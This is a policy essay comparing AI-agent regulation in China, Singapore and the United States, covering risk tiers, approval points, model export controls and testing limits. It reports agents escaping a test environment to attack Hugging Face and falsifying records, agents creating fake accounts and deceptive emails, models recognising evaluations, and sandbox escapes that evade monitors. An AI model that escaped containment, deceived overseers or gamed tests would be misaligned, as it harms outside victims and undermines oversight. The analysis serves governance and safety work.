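Point 11 also grades agents by field and potential impact. In sensitive sectors and key industries, regulators decide what agents may do, and can require companies to file their products with the authorities, test them and recall faulty ones. For everyday uses such as entertainment and office work, the Opinions rely on self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and industry codes. Because the two gradings are independent, an office assistant in a lightly regulated field can still face a reserved decision, and a hospital's agent may make small decisions by itself.

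Point 9 calls for security standards across the full life cycle, which it lists as development, deployment, application and maintenance. Like the TADL scheme, it leaves out retirement.

Under point 4, officials are to explore platforms where agents would register and receive a digital identity. An entry could show who developed the agent, how it is deployed, what it can do and which certificates it holds. This would help a server's owner trace a well-behaved agent that made a mistake. It would have helped Hugging Face less in July, because an agent that logs in with somebody else's credentials doesn't present its own identity.

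### Are the Opinions binding?

The Opinions are policy guidance and do not themselves create enforceable duties for companies. They set no penalties and no date of entry into force, and many of their points are requests for officials to "explore" or "study" something. The official English report, Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026), calls them "implementation guidelines". In the press briefing translated by Geopolitechs, the internet regulator promised supporting policies as the next step.

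Some accounts confusingly date the change to July 2026. Zhao's *China's new AI rules* lists the Opinions among three developments that China introduced that month, alongside rules on AI ethics and on human-like AI. However, Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker entry, *China*, records the Opinions' adoption on 8 May and no later step. The July date may belong to one of the other two developments.

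The Opinions direct the work of the three agencies and other officials. Companies must obey existing law and any binding rules the agencies write next. A general AI law was still a plan. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* reports that the State Council's 2026 work programme called for faster progress on AI legislation. On 3 July the internet regulator published a draft revision of its rules for online information services that would require providers to get official approval. A law professor quoted in 央视新闻's *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026) says these services now include agents.

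The industry ministry's notice of 6 November has more practical force, because it uses the tests that telecoms equipment undergoes before joining the network. It covers phones, tablets, wearables and similar devices with a preinstalled agent, according to 周 (2026), in *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理*. The notice calls for a risk assessment and more detailed network-access tests. Before sending an upgrade to devices already in use, a company must write a plan, have experts assess it and seek comments. The notice also encourages app developers to declare whether they allow agents to operate their apps. It could cover the office assistant if a phone maker preinstalled that assistant, but it doesn't appear to cover a coding agent on a company's server.

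Courts may give the Opinions some indirect weight. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, reports that China's Supreme People's Court makes liability for software-based generative AI depend on fault, and that the official commentary calls for more care from providers as a system's autonomy rises. A judge deciding how much care a provider owed could look at the three classes, although the Opinions don't provide for this.

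### Singapore's approval points

Singapore's minister for digital development launched the country's framework at Davos on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. IMDA issued version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June. The new version adds case studies, material on risks from groups of agents, and a process for reviewing changes.

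The framework has four dimensions: assessing and limiting risks in advance, making people accountable, applying technical controls, and helping users act responsibly. It has no tiers. Instead, a company judges each use by how bad a failure would be and how likely it is. A failure is worse if the agent can access sensitive data or take irreversible actions, and more likely if the agent has more autonomy, handles complicated tasks or is exposed to outside systems.

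IMDA prefers to limit an agent's access and autonomy with barriers in the software rather than instructions in a prompt. Companies should make a tool unavailable to any agent that shouldn't use it, and build the steps of a required procedure into the workflow in order. One case study describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use and the most it may pay out. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it, so a malicious prompt can't raise the payment limit.

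IMDA recommends human approval at four kinds of point:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data;
- irreversible ones, such as deleting data permanently, sending messages or making payments;
- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work;
- anything else the user chooses, such as purchases above a certain amount.

If the approver can't be reached, or the agent tries something that no approval policy covers, the action should be refused by default. IMDA also suggests tracking how often people reject or change the agent's actions and how quickly they respond, since a low rejection rate may mean that they approve everything without checking. A low rate may also mean that the agent performs well, and a company could find out which by occasionally inserting a request that people ought to refuse.

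Dayos, an automation company, grades its agent's authority by action. It scored each type of IT support request by how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. For about 60% of requests, including password resets, the agent acts once the requester confirms its proposal. For another 30%, the agent finds the fault and proposes a repair, which an engineer must approve. The agent doesn't handle the last 10%, which include security changes and releases to live systems.

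The scheme is clear, but its categories overlap. Dayos puts "access requests" in the lowest tier and "permission modifications" in the highest, although granting an access request usually modifies a permission. It also wrongly treats password resets as fully reversible. If an impostor obtains a reset, the company can reset the password again, but the impostor may already have read private files.

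### The three agents under both

Because the Opinions give no list of decisions, the Chinese classes below are plausible readings and not official ones.

| | Office assistant | Coding agent | Penetration-testing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: field | Everyday: office work | Probably everyday at a retailer | Unclear at a retailer; probably sensitive at a bank or power company |
| China: open to the agent | Sorting mail, finding a free hour | Reading and testing code | Scanning the listed machines |
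| China: needs authorisation | Booking travel within the spending limit | Copying a fix to the test server; releasing it to customers | Breaking into a listed machine |
| China: reserved to the user | Raising the spending limit | Taking over an administrator's account | Adding a machine to the list, with the client's consent |
| Singapore: main control | Approval for emails to outsiders and large purchases | Approval for releases, deletions and unfamiliar databases | Technical block on every address outside the contract |

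The Opinions promote software engineering as one of many uses for agents, which makes strict treatment of the coding agent less likely. They also call for preventing the use of agents in automated attacks, but don't mention authorised security tests. A security firm in China would therefore have to rely on other rules to show that its penetration-testing agent is allowed.

Singapore's approach also creates some practical problems. The office assistant sends emails unattended, but IMDA counts sending messages among the irreversible actions that should require approval. Approving every email could take an employee as long as writing them, so a company would probably limit approval to emails with new contacts or attachments. The penetration-testing agent is supposed to try things nobody has planned, so it couldn't do its job if it refused every action without an established policy. Its policies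 should therefore specify permitted targets and leave the choice of technique mostly open.

### Crossing a line in the middle of a task

In the first section, the coding agent was fixing a login page when the database refused its connection and it found an administrator's password in a settings file. Suppose it runs with the default approval rules of CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding agent, which is another of IMDA's case studies. The task would go like this:

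1. The agent reads the login code. Reading files needs no approval.
2. It edits the code. The developer approves, and the approval lasts for the session.
3. It runs commands to test the fix, copy it to the server and query the database. The developer approves them, and these approvals are permanent for the project or command.
4. It opens the settings file and finds the password. This counts as reading, so the software doesn't ask anyone.
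5. It runs the database command again, now with the administrator's password.

The fifth step is the one that should be reserved, but software that compares commands with a list of approved ones may let it through because only the account has changed. CodeBuddy has a second check that can require new approval when an approved type of command looks suspicious. In IMDA's example, the check detects a second command attached to a routine web request, which writes an unexpected file. But a login with a valid password might not look suspicious. The database could block the login more dependably by refusing the administrator's account whenever the request comes from the agent's machine.

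If a check does catch it, the software may ask the developer for approval. The developer wants the login page to work and may well say yes, but the database isn't theirs. IMDA's rule is that users can't give agents more access than they have themselves, so the request should go to whoever runs the database. Point 6 of the Chinese Opinions gives reserved decisions to "the user" and doesn't mention other owners. This is a serious omission for agents on networks, because the victim of a break-in is usually not the user.

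A refusal also leaves the job half done. The agent has already replaced files on the test server, and a similar interruption on a live server could stop customers from logging in. The software would have to restore the old files before waiting for an answer. The Opinions call for tools to recover from non-compliant behaviour, and IMDA suggests fallback solutions for catastrophic failures, but neither explains what to do with a half-finished task.

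A scheme that grades only whole systems, such as the EU's, would not have reacted to the fifth step.

### Grading actions or grading systems

As the example shows, the main advantage of grading actions is that controls apply when an agent attempts something dangerous, while ordinary work can continue. Grading actions also works when an agent does something harmful in pursuit of a harmless purpose.

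But a series of permitted actions can add up to a forbidden one. The office assistant might be allowed to read a customer list and answer a supplier's email. If that email contains hidden instructions, the assistant could use both permissions to leak the list. IMDA recommends taint tracing, in which the company maps every route that untrusted data can take through the system. This requires looking at the whole agent. Testing, filing and recall also apply to a product, because a regulator can't recall a single action.

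The two approaches work better together. The grade of the system determines how much a company must prove before release, and the grade of the action determines when the agent must stop. The pharmaceutical company MSD, another of IMDA's case studies, already does something similar. It sorts its agents into five levels of agency, reviews the higher levels more strictly, and is building software that enforces its policies on agents as they run. It won't allow the higher levels of autonomy until that software is in place.

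HKU's *智能体规范应用与创新发展实施意见- Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) calls China's approach top-down and Singapore's bottom-up, though China's Opinions combine the two on paper. The description is right for the sensitive sectors, but the two countries differ less on office and entertainment agents, where both governments leave most of the work to companies.

### Published rules and actual enforcement

In China, the adoption of agents has outpaced enforceable rules. A survey cited by 周 and colleagues found that the share of Chinese companies using agents rose from 17.3% at the end of 2024 to 40.3% in the first half of 2026. In their November report, 周 and colleagues credit the government with seven national standards on connecting agents to one another, but mention no filing, recall or penalty under the Opinions. They still list privacy leaks, agents exceeding their authority and loss of control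 as obstacles to wider use.

Much of the visible follow-up consists of industry pledges. On 4 November, 20 organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, launched a self-discipline convention with eight measures, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026). 财经网's *中国信通院、腾讯、蚂蚁、阿里、抖音等共同起草发布智能体发展自律公约* (2026) describes the convention as a way of carrying out the Opinions. The measures cover security and users' rights as well as growth, such as speeding up the use of agents in industry.

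Geopolitechs summarises the Chinese approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". It reports that many Chinese experts think warnings about loss of control wrongly assume that agents have unlimited resources and permissions. These experts say people can cap an agent's computing power, spending and access, or switch it off. Such limits are worth having, but OpenAI's restrictions on its agents' access failed in July.

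Singapore's evidence is more detailed, but it comes mostly from companies that volunteered their own cases. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees and auditing a sample of its agent's automatic actions every two weeks. The case study doesn't give the number of wrong actions those audits found, which would be more useful for judging the tiers.

A joint test by Google and Singaporean government agencies is more informative because it includes failures. The agencies tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. In some runs, malicious text led the agent to visit arbitrary web addresses. When helping people apply for social assistance, the agent often included unnecessary personal details, sometimes because it treated all the information it had been given as required.

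GovTech introduced coding agents in stages from October 2025, at first only on low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. Its staff found the constant approval requests tiring, so it now lets users choose a sandbox in which the agent can run some commands without asking. This is reasonable only if GovTech tests the sandbox as carefully as it would have checked the approvals.

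## How does the United States restrict models by capability?

The United States has no general AI law like the EU's. In June 2026 its federal government began to restrict individual models because of their ability to attack computers. In less than a month it used a voluntary programme for early government access, an export-control directive and an informal request to limit a release. All three applied to models and the companies that train them, not to the agents that other companies build on those models.

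The trigger was Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, the company thought the model was too good at finding software flaws for general release.

### From a voluntary order to a forced withdrawal

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, directs officials to design a voluntary framework with developers (the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help to choose those partners. The draft had allowed 90 days, but industry representatives argued that this would slow releases (EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*).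 The order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing. Just Security points out that the president could not lawfully have required licences without existing statutory authority or a new law.

On 9 June Anthropic released one underlying model as two products. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. On 12 June the Commerce Department placed both under export controls, which the law firm Greenberg Traurig describes as the first known American use of those powers in this way.

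Export controls also cover "deemed exports", in which a foreign national gets access to controlled technology inside the United States. The directive therefore barred access by all foreign nationals, wherever they were, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

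The government acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, it found that many weaker ones could identify the same flaws and that all eight it named, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 deprived attackers of very little. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this account. But according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive gave no specific details of the security concern, so outsiders have no official reasoning to compare with the company's account.

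The Commerce Department let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, and it blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Each blocked request goes to an older model, Opus 4.8, so a coding agent built on Fable 5 could switch models in the middle of a task even if its deployer had changed nothing.

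### The limited release of GPT-5.6

The White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch. OpenAI complied on 26 June but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default.

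The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the company had a "green light", and the general release followed on 9 July. A White House official objected to the phrase, saying, "No such permission is required or granted" (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)).

On 8 July, between the approval and the release, OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The review could not have prevented this, because the 30 days before release would never have begun for the unreleased prototype behind most of the attack. The America First Policy Institute proposes extending disclosure to any system that reaches a developer's state-of-the-art level, at any stage of development. LawAI, a legal research institute, wants mandatory incident reports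 and more visibility into companies' internal use of their models. Either change would bring the federal scheme closer to life-cycle regulation.

### Who decides, and what is secret

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. On 4 August the White House went through the finished framework with leading AI companies, but it did not publish the text. Outsiders know about the framework only from the order and from people who attended or heard about the meetings.

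| Question | What is known | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present national security risks | The test, the pass mark and the list of models |
| What happens during review? | Up to 30 days in a high-security environment, with logs of who uses the model; several offices take part | The detailed terms |
| Who gets early access? | "Trusted partners", whom developers and the government select together | Their names, and whether foreign governments qualify |

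A source quoted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) said that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" has a clear definition. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026), a Lawfare analysis, noted that the framework was still unpublished and that it was unclear who had access to the text.

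Under one reported term, a laboratory's employees would have limited access to their own model during the review. This would reduce the risk from internal use for a month at most. Companies were also encouraged to submit models close to launch, when agents built on them may already have been running internally for months.

The framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports an explicit statement that nothing in it restricts such models after release, though The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that officials might add them later. Nobody can recall an open model once it is released, so a review before release would be more valuable for an open model than for a closed one. But many of the open models that worry Washington come from Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, which have little reason to volunteer for review.

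### Developers' own thresholds

Because the government's threshold is classified, the companies' own safety frameworks are the nearest public equivalent. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its version of April 2025, has two levels for cybersecurity:

- **High:** the model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. It might automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws.
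- **Critical:** with tools but no human help, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

A model at High needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model at Critical needs them during development too.

OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was below Critical. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but it didn't produce a complete working exploit by itself. OpenAI said it chose a phased release partly because no benchmark captures every way of using a model or combining it with other tools. As safeguards, OpenAI trained Sol to refuse prohibited requests and used classifiers that could pause a risky answer while a larger model reviewed the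 conversation. Staff could then examine an account's behaviour over many conversations. OpenAI also spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours on automated attempts to find prompts that would defeat the safeguards in many situations.

About two weeks after that assessment, Sol played a smaller part in the attack on Hugging Face. The attack shows that a model can contribute to a serious break-in without reaching Critical. That threshold measures an expert's skill at building exploits, while some of the agents got in with credentials that people had left exposed. The attack doesn't show that the safeguards failed, because OpenAI had reduced them for that test.

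Anthropic's published rules for Fable 5 work differently. They grade the request and not the model, as Anthropic explains in its account of the classifiers:

| Category | Examples | Fable 5's intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, tampering with logs | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, gaining higher privileges, developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
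| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems; finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, apart from mistakes |

Anthropic also classes finding flaws as high-risk if other widely available models could not find them. The boundary therefore depends on what other models can do, and a request becomes less dangerous to answer once a rival's widely available model can find the same flaws. A fixed threshold such as OpenAI's is easier to check, but it can't account for what attackers already have.

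These grades still describe only the request. Anthropic's list of benign uses includes general IT and cloud administration, so "Restart the database" is a routine request whether the agent has a key to a test server or an administrator's password for a hospital.

### The same ability for defenders only

According to Anthropic, a legitimate penetration test differs from a crime in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A classifier that reads only the conversation can't verify either. Under differential access, the provider tries to solve this by vetting customers in advance and giving approved defenders a capability it withholds from everyone else.

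The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, made a standard case for restricting models by capability in *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, its March 2026 submission to CAISI. It argues that training a model to behave well is not enough to secure highly capable agents, and that providers should reserve the strongest cyber abilities for organisations that have the expertise and internal controls to use them responsibly, and whose actions others can trace. Such programmes already exist, but each laboratory runs its own with opaque criteria, and approval by one does not carry over to another. The foundation proposes that CAISI develop a common credential that a defender could use with any provider.

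The second part of the submission covers the period after access is granted, because an agent can depart from its purpose even when its credentials are valid. The think tank wants separate oversight of running agents, with the ability to intervene. A standard reporting format would include near misses, such as blocked actions and contained prompt injections. The think tank also suggests "risk budgets" that limit an agent's total exposure over a long task. For the penetration-testing agent, a budget could allow many harmless scans but only a few attempts to change a live system.

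Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are a working example of the first part. A retail company that asks Fable 5 to break into its own network should get a refusal, while a Glasswing partner can use Mythos 5 for defensive work. The June order similarly directs officials to make covered models easier to access, where appropriate, for operators of critical infrastructure such as rural hospitals and community banks.

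Such schemes usually fail to help defenders who aren't already on the list. The leading commercial models' filters hindered Hugging Face's analysis of the July attack, and the company had no time to apply for special access. A portable credential would help if companies obtained it before they needed it. Access can also depend on nationality. Under the June controls, even Anthropic's foreign partners lost access to Mythos 5, and American organisations regained it first.

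Vetting the customer does not make the agent safe either. Nolan reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, about as trustworthy a user as a provider could find, recorded 19 unauthorised actions during its cybersecurity tests in July, against real people and organisations that had not agreed to take part. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The agents created false identities on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had legitimate access to the models, and had given them internet access and switched off key safety classifiers.

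### California and New York

State law imposes some binding duties on frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, defines a frontier model as one whose training used more than 10²⁶ FLOPs, ten times the EU's threshold. Llama 3.1 405B is above the EU threshold but below California's. The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

Those large developers must publish a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks and reduce them. Each company chooses its own capability thresholds, because the law sets none, and must follow the framework it publishes. Before releasing a new frontier model, the company must publish a report on it. Unlike the federal framework, SB 53 covers internal use. A large developer must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the catastrophic risk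 from using its own models internally.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It is doubtful that the attack on Hugging Face would qualify. Most of the definition requires death, bodily injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The only other qualifying incident is one in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents falsified some records, but it is arguable whether their conduct met the other conditions. Developers may therefore not have to report a break-in at another company, even one that involves stolen credentials and copied code.

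Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to the Californian law. The act gives large developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Under that agreement, it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The federal government prefers a single national policy. The law firm Lathrop GPM links the June order to a December 2025 order on federal pre-emption, the replacement of state AI laws with federal ones. But a president can't repeal a state law by order, so displacing these two laws would take an act of Congress or a court ruling.

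### The three agents

Suppose all three example agents run on one strong closed model from a large American developer.

| Rule | Office assistant | Coding agent | Penetration-testing agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| June order | No tier for the agent; its model may be covered | The same | The same |
| SB 53 | Duties for the model's developer only | The same | The same |
| OpenAI's thresholds | One rating for the model | The same | The same |
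| Anthropic's request categories | Mostly outside cybersecurity | Mostly benign, with some false alarms | High-risk dual use: blocked on Fable 5 |
| Effect of a new administrator's password | None | None | None |

Only Anthropic's categories distinguish between the agents, and they do it well. The security firm would have to apply for a product such as Mythos 5, while the retail company could keep using the ordinary one. But the retail company's access would not change if it gave its coding agent the password to the live order database, because the agent would send the same kinds of request as before. Executive Order 14409 mentions AI agents only once, in a passage on prosecuting people who use them for unlawful access.

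The rules also miss agents that run on models below the frontier. A small, older model with administrator rights over a company's network falls below every threshold in the table. The security firm could also run its agent on an open model, which the federal framework excludes. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, was one of the eight models that reproduced the exploit in Anthropic's tests.

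Just Security argues that AI review differs from drug approval because a drug has a known formula, while a model behaves differently depending on the systems it connects to. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, also consider a system's tools, permissions and surroundings when judging whether it is at the frontier. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they assessed had relatively stable arrangements for limiting permissions and controlling deployment, so the gap is not unique to the United States.

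### A statute or discretion?

Critics from left and right say the federal arrangement is a licensing system in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) took that view in June. Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the controls on Anthropic were an implicit threat to every other developer. The timing supports this, since OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 two weeks later. But developers in June 2026 had no published criteria, deadline or route of appeal, all of which an ordinary licence has.

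Discretion has advantages. The government acted three days after Fable 5's release, much faster than Congress could have. Models improve quickly, so a threshold written into a statute may soon be out of date. Secrecy also helps, because a published test would let developers train for it and could show attackers which abilities matter most. Even Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

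These reasons justify keeping the test confidential and easy to update, but not hiding who may restrict a model, on what grounds and for how long. Conner imagines an administration that secretly gives one political party's national committee early access to a powerful model and denies it to the other party's. Nothing in the public rules would expose this. Lori Trahan, a member of Congress who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency in charge so that people can see and question its decisions.

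Anthropic, the company that lost the most from the June directive, also thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a transparent process set by statute. Conner would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

The argument for a statute is stronger, and the June episode suggests what the law should contain. The dispute was over whether the bypass gave attackers anything they couldn't get from other models, which tests could answer. Anthropic and its partners have since proposed scoring a bypass by that gain, the number of attacks it helps with, the effort it takes and how easily others could find it. A law could require the government to give written reasons on points like these within a few days, to the company if not to the public, and could make the restriction lapse unless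 a court extended it. Officials could still have acted on the first evening in June, but they would then have had to explain why Fable 5 was more dangerous than the eight models that stayed on sale.

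## Can a tier be measured and enforced?

A risk tier is useful only if a regulator can identify which agents belong in it and act when a company puts an agent in the wrong tier. Critics doubt that either is practical. They gained more evidence in 2026, but much of it counts against tiers based on tested ability and has little bearing on tiers based on permissions.

### Models that notice the test

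A safety test should predict how a model will behave in use, but the prediction is less reliable if the model notices the test and adjusts. Anthropic looked for this in Claude Mythos 5.2 by reading the model's internal states during automated audits of its behaviour. A judge model scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But as cheema argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the company gives little or no estimate of the effect, so readers can't tell whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

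Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of the same model. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

In AISI's own tests in July, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Their training may have improved, or they may more often realise that they are being evaluated. The better behaviour would justify a lower tier only if it came from improved training.

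Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the evaluation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated people, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

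A tier rule could follow this advice by treating good and bad results differently. Breaking into a test network proves that a model is capable of it, whether or not the model recognized the network as a test. Failure or good behavior is much weaker evidence that a model is safe. A bad result should therefore move an agent up a tier at once, while a good one shouldn't be enough to move it down. The drawback is that some harmless agents would stay in a strict tier longer than necessary.

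### Monitors that miss things

Tests before release would matter less if monitors reliably caught agents that misbehave in use. Developers commonly have one AI model monitor another by reading its actions, its written reasoning or both. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked the properties these monitors depend on and found that many were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

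One of these properties is that models need to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, reports that AISI measured this with mathematics problems. Without writing out its working, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model had solved problems that would take about six minutes.

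AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with under 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The weak sandbox and the lack of model safeguards made the monitor's task harder, but it still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. Because AISI instructed the models to escape, the experiment doesn't measure how often an agent would try on its own.

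AISI still considers monitoring useful. But before a company gets a lower tier for using a monitor, it should have to show that the monitor catches misbehavior by the particular model it is used on.

### How exact is an ability score?

Defining a tier by METR's time horizon might appeal to lawmakers because it is a single number in familiar units, the hours a person would need to do a task. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

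Suppose a law put every model with a horizon above 24 hours in the top tier, and a new model's horizon was measured at 15 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The new model's true horizon could then be anywhere from 6.5 to 34.5 hours, so nobody could tell whether it belonged in the top tier. At METR's doubling rate, a factor of 2.3 equals about four months of progress. But the doubling time itself changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

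The scale is also uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a legislature spaced its tiers at equal multiples, a model could pass quickly through one tier and stay in the next for a long time.

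Work with no checkable answer is even harder to grade. METR added more open-ended tasks in November. In one of them, models had to score philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America.

A regulator can avoid much of this trouble by testing directly whether a model can break into computer networks, since a general time horizon is only a rough guide to that ability. Any threshold also needs a safety margin. If the measurement could be off by four months of progress, the duties should begin at least that far below the level lawmakers consider dangerous.

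### The falling price of a dangerous ability

In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The quickest of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful attacks on AISI's Zero Energy network used an estimated $50 of computing. If that cost fell at Epoch AI's rate, the figures would be:

| December | Cost of one attempt | Attempts for $1,000 |
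|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $50 | 20 |
| 2027 | $3.85 | 260 |
| 2028 | $0.30 | 3,380 |
| 2029 | $0.02 | about 44,000 |

The example assumes that a rate estimated from benchmarks applies to break-ins, that it stays steady for three years, and that nobody improves the network's defences. It also starts from the quickest attempt, and slower ones may have cost more. The rate can vary a lot between tests. In Epoch AI's own example, the price of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in under 18 months, from 30 cents a question to four hundredths of a cent. At a steady rate of 13-fold a year, it would have fallen about 47-fold in 18 months.

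Costs fall partly because cheaper models catch up with expensive ones. A tier for "any model that can break into a defended network" might cover a handful of models today but could cover the model behind an ordinary office assistant within a few years. A threshold in training compute has the opposite problem, since a growing number of capable models would fall below it.

One option is to let the threshold change over time. Qiao and colleagues define frontier AI without a fixed figure for size or computing power, because the boundary shifts as the technology improves. Ning and Ding propose writing the procedure for changing tiers into the rules, including notices to makers and deployers and a grace period to meet the new duties.

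Whether the threshold should move depends on the danger it addresses. Once a hundred models can break into networks, criminals gain little from one more, so the threshold for limiting who may use a model can rise as the most capable models improve. But the threshold for containment duties should stay where it is, even if it eventually covers thousands of companies, because an agent that accidentally escapes its sandbox does as much damage as it would have done when it was the only one of its kind. Those duties would have to be cheap and largely automatic, and a grace period for them would make little sense.

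### Understated reach

A company that wants a lower tier can describe its agent vaguely. "Supports the engineering team" sounds harmless, but it could describe an agent that has a password for the live order database. Other companies will describe their agents wrongly by mistake. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, believe that staff in most organisations now use agents without the organisation's approval, often without the directors' knowledge. They present this as their understanding rather than a survey result, but if they are even partly right, many declarations will be incomplete.

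Tiers based on permissions are the best answer because an inspector can check them without taking the company's word. The company's systems record most of an agent's access, so an inspector could compare the company's declaration with the accounts and keys those systems have issued. The result doesn't depend on whether a model noticed a test, and falling prices don't affect it. The record also changes the same day somebody gives the agent a new password.

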